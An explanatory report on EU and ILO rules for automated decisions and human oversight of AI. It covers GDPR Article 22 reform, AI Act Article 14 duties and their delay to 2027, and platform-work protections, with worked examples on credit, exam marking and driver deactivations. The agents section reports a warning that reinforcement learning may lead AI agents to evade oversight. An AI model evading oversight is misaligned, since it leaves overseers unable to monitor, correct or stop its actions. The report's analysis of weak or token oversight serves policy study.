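A proposed change to the contract condition would matter more to the nurse. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, so his argument that the bank has loan officers would fail. Under the explanatory recital in the first compromise text of the Council of the EU (2026), a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions, but it need not compare the machine with a person. The requirement that the decision be "necessary" would therefore seem to have little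 effect in a typical application for credit.

### What the Council has agreed

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, must agree on the package with the European Parliament. The EU Council's first compromise, in February 2026, seemed to remove the change to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the removal.

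Part of the change soon returned. In an explanatory note of 17 April, the Presidency, which chairs the negotiations, presented a new version of Article 22 that "preserves the structure of the prohibition" (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). But recital 38 repeated the Commission's point that, for contracts, a company need not show that only a machine could take the decision. The third compromise, circulated in May, again gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and listed the same safeguards as the present law (Council of the EU, 2026). In June, the Presidency left both the article and the recital unchanged (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

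The governments had rejected the Commission's general permission but accepted much of its practical effect on contracts. The June text would still prohibit fully automated decisions about the nurse by default, but his bank could rely on an exception much more easily. Little would change for welfare claimants, because authorities mostly rely on laws rather than contracts.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The mandate probably keeps the June approach to Article 22. The last-minute dispute that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* was about trade secrets, and the ambassadors had left the wording on automated decisions unchanged in the last drafts before the summer. This is an inference, however, and other provisions did change after June. In June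 the Presidency declined to include a special article on using personal data for AI, but *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, shows that the October text contains one. The negotiations will be based on the wording of the mandate itself, document 14756/26.

Those negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The date may slip, as members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo reports, and in early October Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political camps still far apart. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's mandate, though the German objections Rudl reports concerned other matters, such as cookies and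 the lack of an impact assessment. The present Article 22 continues to apply until both institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect.

### Would a permission be worse than a ban?

Business groups think the Council has given up too much of the reform. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, calls the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that draws on work by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, complains that the Council is trimming the law itself while expanding the recitals. This leaves more interpretation to regulators, whose strict readings made reform necessary, according to the commentary. The treatment of Article 22 partly fits this complaint. The Presidency used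 a recital to explain when a contract makes automation necessary, and recitals guide courts but cannot override the articles.

The case for certainty is good, because an online lender has to decide whether to build an automated system before any court rules on whether it is "necessary". Cost matters too, especially for small loans. If someone borrows €300 for three months at 12 percent a year, the lender earns €9 in interest, while half an hour of a loan officer's time at €40 an hour costs €20. A lender that had to pay this for every application would probably stop offering such loans or charge much more for them, and the people who need small loans are often those with the least money.

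A ban also gives a bank a reason to employ someone merely to confirm the machine's refusals. The applicant then gets neither a real human decision nor the safeguards that come with an automated one. If the law let the bank automate openly, the bank would have less reason to present automated decisions as human ones, and more applicants would learn that they can contest the result.

The rights group EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. The worry is reasonable, because a company that automates to save money has little reason to pay for careful reviewers.

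EDRi also objects to a less prominent part of the Commission's package, which would let companies refuse or charge for some requests for personal data, including requests unrelated to data protection. This may affect the nurse more than the wording of Article 22. The explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case came from the right of access, which the proposal would limit. If the nurse asks how the agency calculated his score because he wants a loan or suspects discrimination, the agency might reply that his purpose is unrelated to data protection.

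The Council's May compromise was more careful because it would require a company to demonstrate that the person had abusive intent. By June, the Presidency was also asking governments about an alternative under which the company would need only reasonable grounds to believe this. Cornelißen reports that the October mandate makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but that the Council did not specify in its announcement how much easier.

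This helps explain why campaigners disagree about the Council's role. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, wrote before the summer that the Council was, surprisingly, defending the GDPR's core protections. After the October vote, noyb accused the same governments of a "digital expropriation" of Europeans over the new article on AI. Both can be right, since a government may want to keep the ban on automated decisions and still let companies train AI systems on people's data.

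For a borrower like the nurse, who complains and knows what to ask for, a ban with exceptions probably differs little from a permission with safeguards. He needs a truthful explanation and a reviewer who can change the result, and either rule can provide both. The difference is larger for applicants who never complain, perhaps because they are ashamed of the refusal or assume the computer must be right. Safeguards that operate only on request don't help them. A ban requires the bank to justify using the machine before anyone objects, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a complaint. This is the best reason to keep the ban, but it is persuasive only if regulators actually do so.

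## What must a human overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand it, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's supplier must make this possible, and the organisation using it must choose overseers with the competence and authority to do it. These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

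### Which systems are high-risk?

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or if it has a purpose listed in the Act's third annex. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, these purposes include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring borrowers, filtering job applications, assessing the risk that travellers pose at a border, and helping judges apply the law. The Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the Council of Europe's treaty, so a crude fixed rule like the South African bank check may not count as one.

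The list of high-risk uses also includes marking exams. If a national exam board buys software to mark school-leavers' history essays, that software is high-risk even if it only proposes grades, according to *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission's page of worked examples.

*High risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it hardly affects the outcome of a decision. The Commission's examples include software that averages marks teachers have already given and software that checks a question paper for ambiguous wording. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

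*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. For example, an exam board's AI marking system would stay in the high-risk class if a teacher approved each mark but had no real power to change it.

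Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that machines take alone, so under data protection law it matters whether a human took part. The AI Act instead borrows its method from product safety law. The maker of a circular saw must fit a guard and an off switch, no matter who uses the saw or how carefully. Similarly, the supplier of essay-marking software must make it controllable whether or not a teacher makes the final decision on each essay.

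### The five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The rule requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of them into the software and specifies others for the deployer, here the exam board, to carry out.

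The examiner who oversees the marking must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions. The provider might tell her that it tested the software on typed essays, and that the software's marks matched experienced examiners' marks less often when an essay was very short. She would then know to check short essays first. She should also be able to see if the average mark for one question fell by six points after an update.

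The examiner must also be able to stay aware of **automation bias**. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a provider could claim to meet it by printing a warning in the manual. A better design would hide the software's mark until the examiner had entered her own. The article doesn't require this, although the word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis for asking for it.

A human overseer must be able to interpret the system's output. Suppose essay-grading software gives a student 48 out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. The score might be the share of expected points that the software found in the essay. It might instead be a prediction of the mark a human examiner would give, with a margin of error of five points, in which case the examiner might have passed the student. An overseer who doesn't know which it means cannot judge whether to trust it.

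The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. If she finds a good argument in an AI-marked essay that is not in the model answer and decides on a mark of 61, the system has to accept 61. Software that only let her send the essay back for another automated marking would not meet this requirement.

Finally, she must be able to **stop the system**, with a stop button or something similar, and have it halt in a safe state. For marking software, a safe state presumably means that no further marks go out. The board also needs to keep enough examiners to mark essays by hand, because nobody will stop the software if the universities are expecting results and there is no other way to produce them.

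The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This is sensible, since a school's placement test does not need the same controls as a border system, but it also lets a provider argue that its customers need very little.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a railway station camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport gate.

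The word "separately" matters because a second checker adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only one in a hundred. But they will tend to make the same mistakes if both are looking at a screen that displays "97 percent match".

EU or national law may drop the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Authorities have most reason to use such systems in these fields, so the exception could matter more than the rule. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they still generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, and they may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

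### From the exam board to the student

The provider's work would be wasted if the deployer, here the exam board, assigned oversight to a trainee with no authority. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to choose people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The requirement for support may be the most useful part, because the Polish employment advisers could override their algorithm on paper but had neither the time nor the backing to do so. However, the Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each essay.

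The board must also use the software according to its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the board has reason to think the software endangers people's rights, it must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is not registered in the EU's database.

The board must tell the student whose essay got 48 that it uses a high-risk system to help decide her mark. After she fails, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect her similarly seriously, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

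The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The board might write that the software proposed a mark of 48 because the essay did not discuss the causes of the war, and that an examiner confirmed the mark. If the student replies that the causes are on page three, Article 86 does not entitle her to have anyone check. To have the essay checked, she would need the board's own appeals procedure, or the GDPR if no human was meaningfully involved.

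AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR provides no right to an explanation. Article 86 would still cover many decisions, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply once a human has genuinely taken part. For example, a woman refused a benefit by a caseworker who relied on an AI risk score would have a right to know what part the score played. In January 2026, the European consumer organisation BEUC asked in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* for guidelines under which deployers would explain such decisions proactively and people could complain if they did not.

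### Can a watcher protect better than an approver?

The examiner could approve every mark before it counts, or she could watch the marking and step in when something looks wrong. In the first case she is a human in the loop, and Baum and Laux call her role constitutive because the decision needs her approval. In the second she is a human on the loop, a role they call corrective.

They argue that oversight under the Act is corrective, even when the same person also approves decisions. They also claim that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than the approver whom Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. Article 14 requires a person who is able to intervene, whereas the wording of Article 22 is satisfied if a human was in the chain of decision, even one who approves everything without reading it.

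Suppose the software gives the wrong result on 400 of the 20,000 essays. In 300 of those cases, the error occurs because the software marks down students who dispute the premise of the question. The other 100 errors have nothing in common.

If a team of approvers confirms nearly everything and corrects one error in ten, it fixes 40 results. A watcher who reads a random sample of 500 essays before the marks go out can expect to find seven or eight of the errors with a common cause, and two or three of the others. If she recognises the pattern, the board can re-mark every essay of the affected type and fix about 300 results. At six minutes an essay, reading the sample takes her 50 hours.

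So the claim holds against careless approvers. Careful approvers who catch 80 percent of errors would need 2,000 hours, but they would correct 320 results, many of them for students with unusual essays whom the watcher missed. Baum and Laux's comparison doesn't show that watching is the better arrangement, because it sets a good watcher against a bad approver. It is also a little unfair to the GDPR, since data protection authorities don't accept token approval either.

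If a person must approve each mark before it is released, their absence only delays the results, whereas wrong marks go out when someone who only monitors the system is absent. This may be why the Act requires people to approve each face match, where a single error can lead to an arrest. Monitoring seems better suited to large numbers of similar decisions whose errors share a cause and are easy to correct.

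Baum and Laux acknowledge other weaknesses. Watching a system demands sustained attention without the engagement of doing the work, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An examiner who no longer marks essays herself will probably get worse at recognising a bad mark. A doctor who has spent years using software that predicts which patients will deteriorate may also come to judge patients much as it does, and is then a less independent check on it.

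Where one person has to both approve decisions and oversee the system, Baum and Laux recommend that someone else review the overall patterns. They also recommend that the software show where the first person's judgment departs from independent benchmarks.

### An overseer to take the blame

If a newspaper revealed hundreds of wrong marks, the exam board could reply that an examiner had approved them all, even though she had four seconds for each essay and no power to delay the results. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

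*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human can see or change. It quotes the scholar Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in February 2025, would have made this worse. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to claim that one did.

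The Act partly addresses this by placing its duties on the provider and the deployer. Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. An organisation that gave its overseer four seconds per essay has probably failed to give her the necessary support. If it blames her, it comes close to admitting a breach, and the logs it must keep may help to prove that breach.

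But each member state decides how far its public authorities, including the exam board, can be fined. Article 26 also does not protect an examiner from a manager who resents her for delaying 20,000 results. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends protection from reprisal, which would be a useful addition.

### How would a regulator know that oversight is effective?

A regulator can easily check whether the board appointed an overseer and sent her on a course, but will find it much harder to tell whether she would notice a wrong mark. Bauer points out that a system's output does not show whether a person is able to oversee it, and that this ability declines when the system is good, because a person who finds nothing to correct for months stops looking.

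*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes a checklist based on the law, with seven checks for human agency and oversight. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. All seven checks examine procedures or features, and none measures how well the overseer performs. For technical robustness, by contrast, the paper includes stress tests and simulated attacks.

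The law is vague here partly because a single article has to cover exam marking, border control and credit scoring. Oversight can still be tested. For example, the board could slip fifty essays with deliberately wrong marks into the examiner's work and count how many she catches. This would identify an overseer who catches only two. A regulator would still have to decide whether thirty is enough, and as Baum and Laux observe, there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

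Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks contracts will have to settle the matter until the duties apply. A supplier could promise to pay the exam board whenever the human back-up fails. If the board can prove only half of the failures, the payment for each proven failure has to be twice the loss it caused to cover the board's losses on average. In some countries, however, courts reduce such payments to the actual loss, and then the promise no longer helps a customer tell a good supplier from a bad one. Even where the promise works, the board receives the money and the student's mark stays at 48.

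### Agents that act before anyone can look

Marking software produces a score and does nothing more until a person acts. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out using other software. If the board told an agent to complete the marking round, the agent would fetch the essays, mark them, enter the results, email the schools and forward the grades to universities overnight, leaving the examiner little to oversee in the morning.

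The Act doesn't mention agents, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, show that agents fit its definition of an AI system, so an agent that marks exams is high-risk like any other marking system. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may lead an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, using such an agent for a high-risk purpose will be unlawful once those requirements apply.

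For other agents, people can set limits in advance. Baum and Laux compare this to a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for a driver to correct but whose sensitivity a human can adjust beforehand. The board could bar its agent from emailing anyone outside the organisation, or from changing a mark by more than ten points. Such limits are probably the only kind of control that works at a fast agent's speed. But they don't obviously satisfy Article 14, which also calls for a person to be able to monitor the system in use and override it in a particular case. They also help only against dangers that somebody foresaw.

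Another proposal would match oversight to how easily people can undo an action, much as UNESCO's Recommendation does for decisions in general. The exam board's agent might sort files and draft marks freely while keeping a log, because anyone can correct a draft. It could also enter marks in the board's records, where an examiner would check a sample before publication. It would need a person's approval to send grades to universities or delete the original essays.

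This directs people's limited attention to actions where a mistake would be permanent, and it fits Article 14, which requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. But whether an action is reversible depends on what other people do next. The board can correct a grade on Tuesday, but it can't restore a university place that went to another student on Monday. An agent can also combine reversible steps into an irreversible result, and many small errors that people could undo may remain because nobody complains. Whoever classifies the actions should therefore consider how long a correction would take and who would have to ask for it. Often the best solution is to make an action easier to undo, for instance by holding all grades for three days before sending them to universities.

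### Why the duties start in December 2027

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed that. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the governments voted on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), took effect on 27 July.

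The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those that mark exams, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The final law fixes these dates, whereas the Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of technical standards, with these dates as the latest possible.

The main reason given was that the standards were late. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standard on human oversight was still a working document in early 2026 and had not gone out for public comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Lawmakers also cited delays in setting up national regulators and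 higher costs than expected. The Council, in a statement on EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, cited competitiveness and legal certainty.

These are fair reasons to delay the design rules in Article 14. They are less convincing for Article 26, since an exam board needs no technical standard to give its overseer training and the authority to overrule the system. According to the law's preamble, the rules will be simpler "without reducing the level of protection", but for sixteen months people affected by listed systems will lack protections they would otherwise have had. The omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that overseers be competent and trained is unchanged.

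It is doubtful that a student could enforce the right to an explanation before December 2027. The right seems to apply already, because the omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. As FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the exam board could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that there is nothing yet to explain.

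Older systems have even longer to comply. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the duties start, it may keep selling the same type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private language school that uses the same marking software as the exam board has no deadline unless the provider changes the design significantly.

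## May an algorithm manage and dismiss workers?

Software that hires, promotes or dismisses people is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the delay to December 2027 affects workers as well as students. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives more specific protection to people who find work through an app. Software may give them jobs, set their pay and rate them, but only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Member states had to write this into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did.

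### What algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management means using software to do work that managers used to do. The OECD's definition, reproduced in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), covers software that fully or partly automates assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. A ride-hailing app can do all of this. It offers drivers trips, sets their fares, tracks their routes and averages their passenger ratings. It may also suspend their accounts.

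Ordinary employers use such tools too. In 2025 the OECD surveyed 6,047 managers in six countries. Wolters Kluwer's labour law blog post *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* reports that 90 percent of the American managers and an average of 79 percent of the European ones worked for firms with at least one such tool. The figures include firms that only schedule shifts by computer, so many of these tools do much less than a ride-hailing app.

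The employer's case for algorithmic management is speed, consistency and cost. A human dispatcher could not match two thousand drivers with three thousand passengers on a busy evening. Software applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a supervisor may give the best shifts to friends. Platforms also have to deal quickly with drivers who cheat or frighten passengers, often with no manager nearby. Still, nearly two-thirds of the managers who used these tools had at least one concern about their trustworthiness.

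Workers complain of errors, pressure and having no one to appeal to. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports on a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on the workers' own accounts and doesn't show how often human managers would have been wrong. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

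Treating all workers alike can be unfair. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders by using a system that cut their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. A human supervisor could have made the same mistake, but would probably have heard the rider's reason first.

### One driver's deactivation

Suppose a driver has worked through a ride-hailing app for four years. Then the city closes a bridge, and he has to take detours. In one week the software records eleven trips that were much longer than the shortest route, and flags him for inflating fares.

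The member states' governments adopted the directive on 14 October 2024. None voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). The directive's best-known rule presumes that someone whose work a platform directs and controls is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, so the driver can rely on them without first being recognised as an employee.

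The platform must have told the driver in writing, by his first working day, that it uses automated systems to monitor him and to take or support decisions about him. It must also have described the types of decision, the main factors behind them and its grounds for suspending or closing accounts. He should therefore already know that long detours can count against him. The platform may not use some data at all, such as his private conversations, his emotional state or anything it collects while he is off duty.

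**Evaluation.** At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and involve their representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or ending its use. An evaluation might show that the software flags dozens of drivers whenever a city closes a road, but it would do little for a driver flagged in March if it isn't due until November.

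The platform must have enough people to oversee the system, with the competence, training and authority to override it. It may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding the system, though an overseer who loses her job may find it hard to prove that this was the reason. The AI Act gives overseers no such protection.

However high the software's confidence score, a person must decide whether to suspend the driver, restrict or close his account, or do anything else that would harm him as much. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because the directive has no exceptions for contract, consent or short suspensions.

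**Explanation and review.** The driver must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can also discuss the facts with a contact person, who must have enough authority and training for that role. He can ask for a review and send a photograph of the closed bridge, and the platform then has two weeks to give him a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate him.

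A driver who normally earns €100 a day and works six days a week loses €1,200 during the two-week wait, because the directive does not require the platform to let him drive in the meantime.

The rights to an explanation and review do not apply to people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules about closing accounts. A driver who really runs his own business may be one of them, so his employment status can still matter.

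Software may continue to allocate trips and set fares without a human. A platform that wanted to get rid of the driver could therefore offer him less work. If his trips fell from twenty a day to two, he could argue that this harmed him as much as a suspension and that a human should have decided it. If they fell to fourteen, that argument would probably fail. He could ask for an explanation in either case, and that might be his only way to find out that the software had downgraded him.

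### What the reviewer in Kraków added

A platform could try to comply by paying someone to confirm every suspension the software proposes. The directive requires a human to take the decision but does not specify how long that person must spend on the file. The best guidance so far comes from cases about the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, which still applies when the human check is only a token one.

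On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers, mostly from Britain, had brought against Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know the logic behind decisions about them, and the GDPR gave them a specific right to this information if the decisions were solely automated. The court held that most of the disputed decisions were, including how the apps assigned trips, how Uber calculated fares and ratings, and how Ola scored the probability that a driver was committing fraud. It also accepted that such decisions significantly affect drivers, whose income depends on them.

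Uber fought hardest over deactivation. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist team in Kraków investigated before anyone closed an account for fraud. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the team contributed or explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

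So a company that relies on human involvement should expect to have to prove it. This helps drivers considerably, because they cannot observe what staff do in an office in Kraków. The court also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. Later in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain the decisions properly to two of the drivers.

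In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate matter, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the fine does not settle how much a human reviewer has to do.

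According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, deactivations for other reasons, and suspensions for suspected fraud.

The same figure weakens the argument that human decisions cost too much. If someone spent two hours on each of those 126 drivers, the year's cases would take one person a little over six weeks of working time. Suspected fraud is harder, because there may be many more cases and a driver can keep cheating while awaiting a decision. A platform will also want to block a driver within minutes if a passenger reports that he is drunk. The directive requires a human decision even then, which means paying people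 to be on duty at night. That expense seems justified, because otherwise a false report could end someone's income without anyone reviewing it, though it will burden a small platform more than Uber.

### Who met the deadline?

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten more countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws that give platform workers employment status. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three of the four countries, all but Lithuania, and found that eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the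 deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the reform to weaken existing labour law.

The delay matters because a directive binds states, and a worker normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If the driver works in Berlin, he cannot sue the platform for missing the two-week deadline. He can ask a German court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might be able to claim damages from Germany. He also keeps his rights under the GDPR, which needs no transposition.

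If a government misses the deadline for transposing a directive, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late. On the day of the deadline for the gig-work directive, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

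### The first global treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which employers and workers vote alongside governments. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, calls it the first binding international labour instrument with express rights concerning automated systems at work.

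The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country has four votes, two for its government and one each for its employers and workers. The governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*. The American delegate objected to a prescriptive, binding convention for such a fast-changing part of the economy.

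Only eight delegates voted against the Convention, some of them from governments, so very few employers' delegates can have voted against it, though some may be among the 36 who abstained. India's employers' and workers' delegates both voted for it while the government abstained, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. Employers may have found the Convention easy to support because its clauses on automated systems leave so much to each country.

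The text of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation when such a system generates a significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", when it generates a decision to withhold money, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the work. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

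The Convention offers the driver less than the directive does. Software may suspend him on its own, and people become involved only if he complains. The platform must then respond "without unreasonable delay", which could mean three days or three months. The Convention also covers only decisions that a system "generates", whereas the directive includes those it supports. If an employee confirmed the suspension, the platform might argue that the employee made the decision, though the Amsterdam court's reasoning suggests a good counterargument.

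Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* recommended human review of any decision affecting working conditions or access to work. Under the final text, however, a driver who gets fewer trips can obtain an explanation but probably not a review.

De Stefano would read the text more broadly, so that suspending an account can include quietly hiding a worker from customers. The Convention prohibits suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and this reading would extend that protection to hidden downgrading. But the ordinary meaning of suspending an account is closer to switching it off, and the EU's drafters found it necessary to mention restrictions separately.

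De Stefano is more convincing on who must carry out a review. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "appropriate" give governments wide discretion, but a review with no human involvement can hardly meet a requirement for appropriate human involvement. De Stefano concludes that a person must be able to examine the facts, consider the worker's explanation and reverse the outcome. The EU welcomed the text on similar grounds in its closing statement to the negotiating committee, EEAS's *ILC114*, which describes human review as the main way to prevent or correct infringements of workers' rights.

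Other governments could disagree, and there is little drafting history to cite against them, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated this article in private. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side, acknowledges that interpretation must therefore rely mainly on the text. A non-binding recommendation might have filled in the details, but the conference ran out of time to finish it, according to Human Rights Watch (reported in Financial Nigeria's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work*).

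Even so, the Convention puts human involvement in its binding text, which the Council of Europe's AI treaty does not. The Convention takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. It will bind only countries that join, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they explain why.

### Workers without an app

Neither the directive nor the Convention protects a warehouse worker whose scanner measures how fast she packs. If her manager dismisses her for scoring 71 against a target of 75, she has to rely on other law. The GDPR's ban does not apply if the manager genuinely considered her case, and the AI Act's duties on employers do not apply yet.

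*Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that her problem is much the same as the driver's, because each depends for a living on someone using a system that the worker cannot examine or effectively challenge. It proposes the Convention's sequence of explanation followed by human review as a model for all workplaces, but accepts that thresholds and remedies may need to vary.

The argument is strong for pay, shifts and performance scores but weaker for dismissal, because most European countries already require employers to justify a dismissal and let the employee challenge it before a court or tribunal. A self-employed driver usually has no such protection. The warehouse worker may still struggle to prove that 71 was the wrong score, so the right to an explanation would probably help her more than a rule that a human must sign the dismissal letter.

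In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers that would require humans to make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes to pay. The Commission can refuse such a request if it gives reasons. It had just begun consulting employers and unions on a Quality Jobs Act, planned for the end of 2026, which could include such rules. Even if the Commission meets that date, Parliament and the governments will have to agree on the text, and if it is a directive, each country will then have to write it into national law.

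## Does human oversight catch machine errors?

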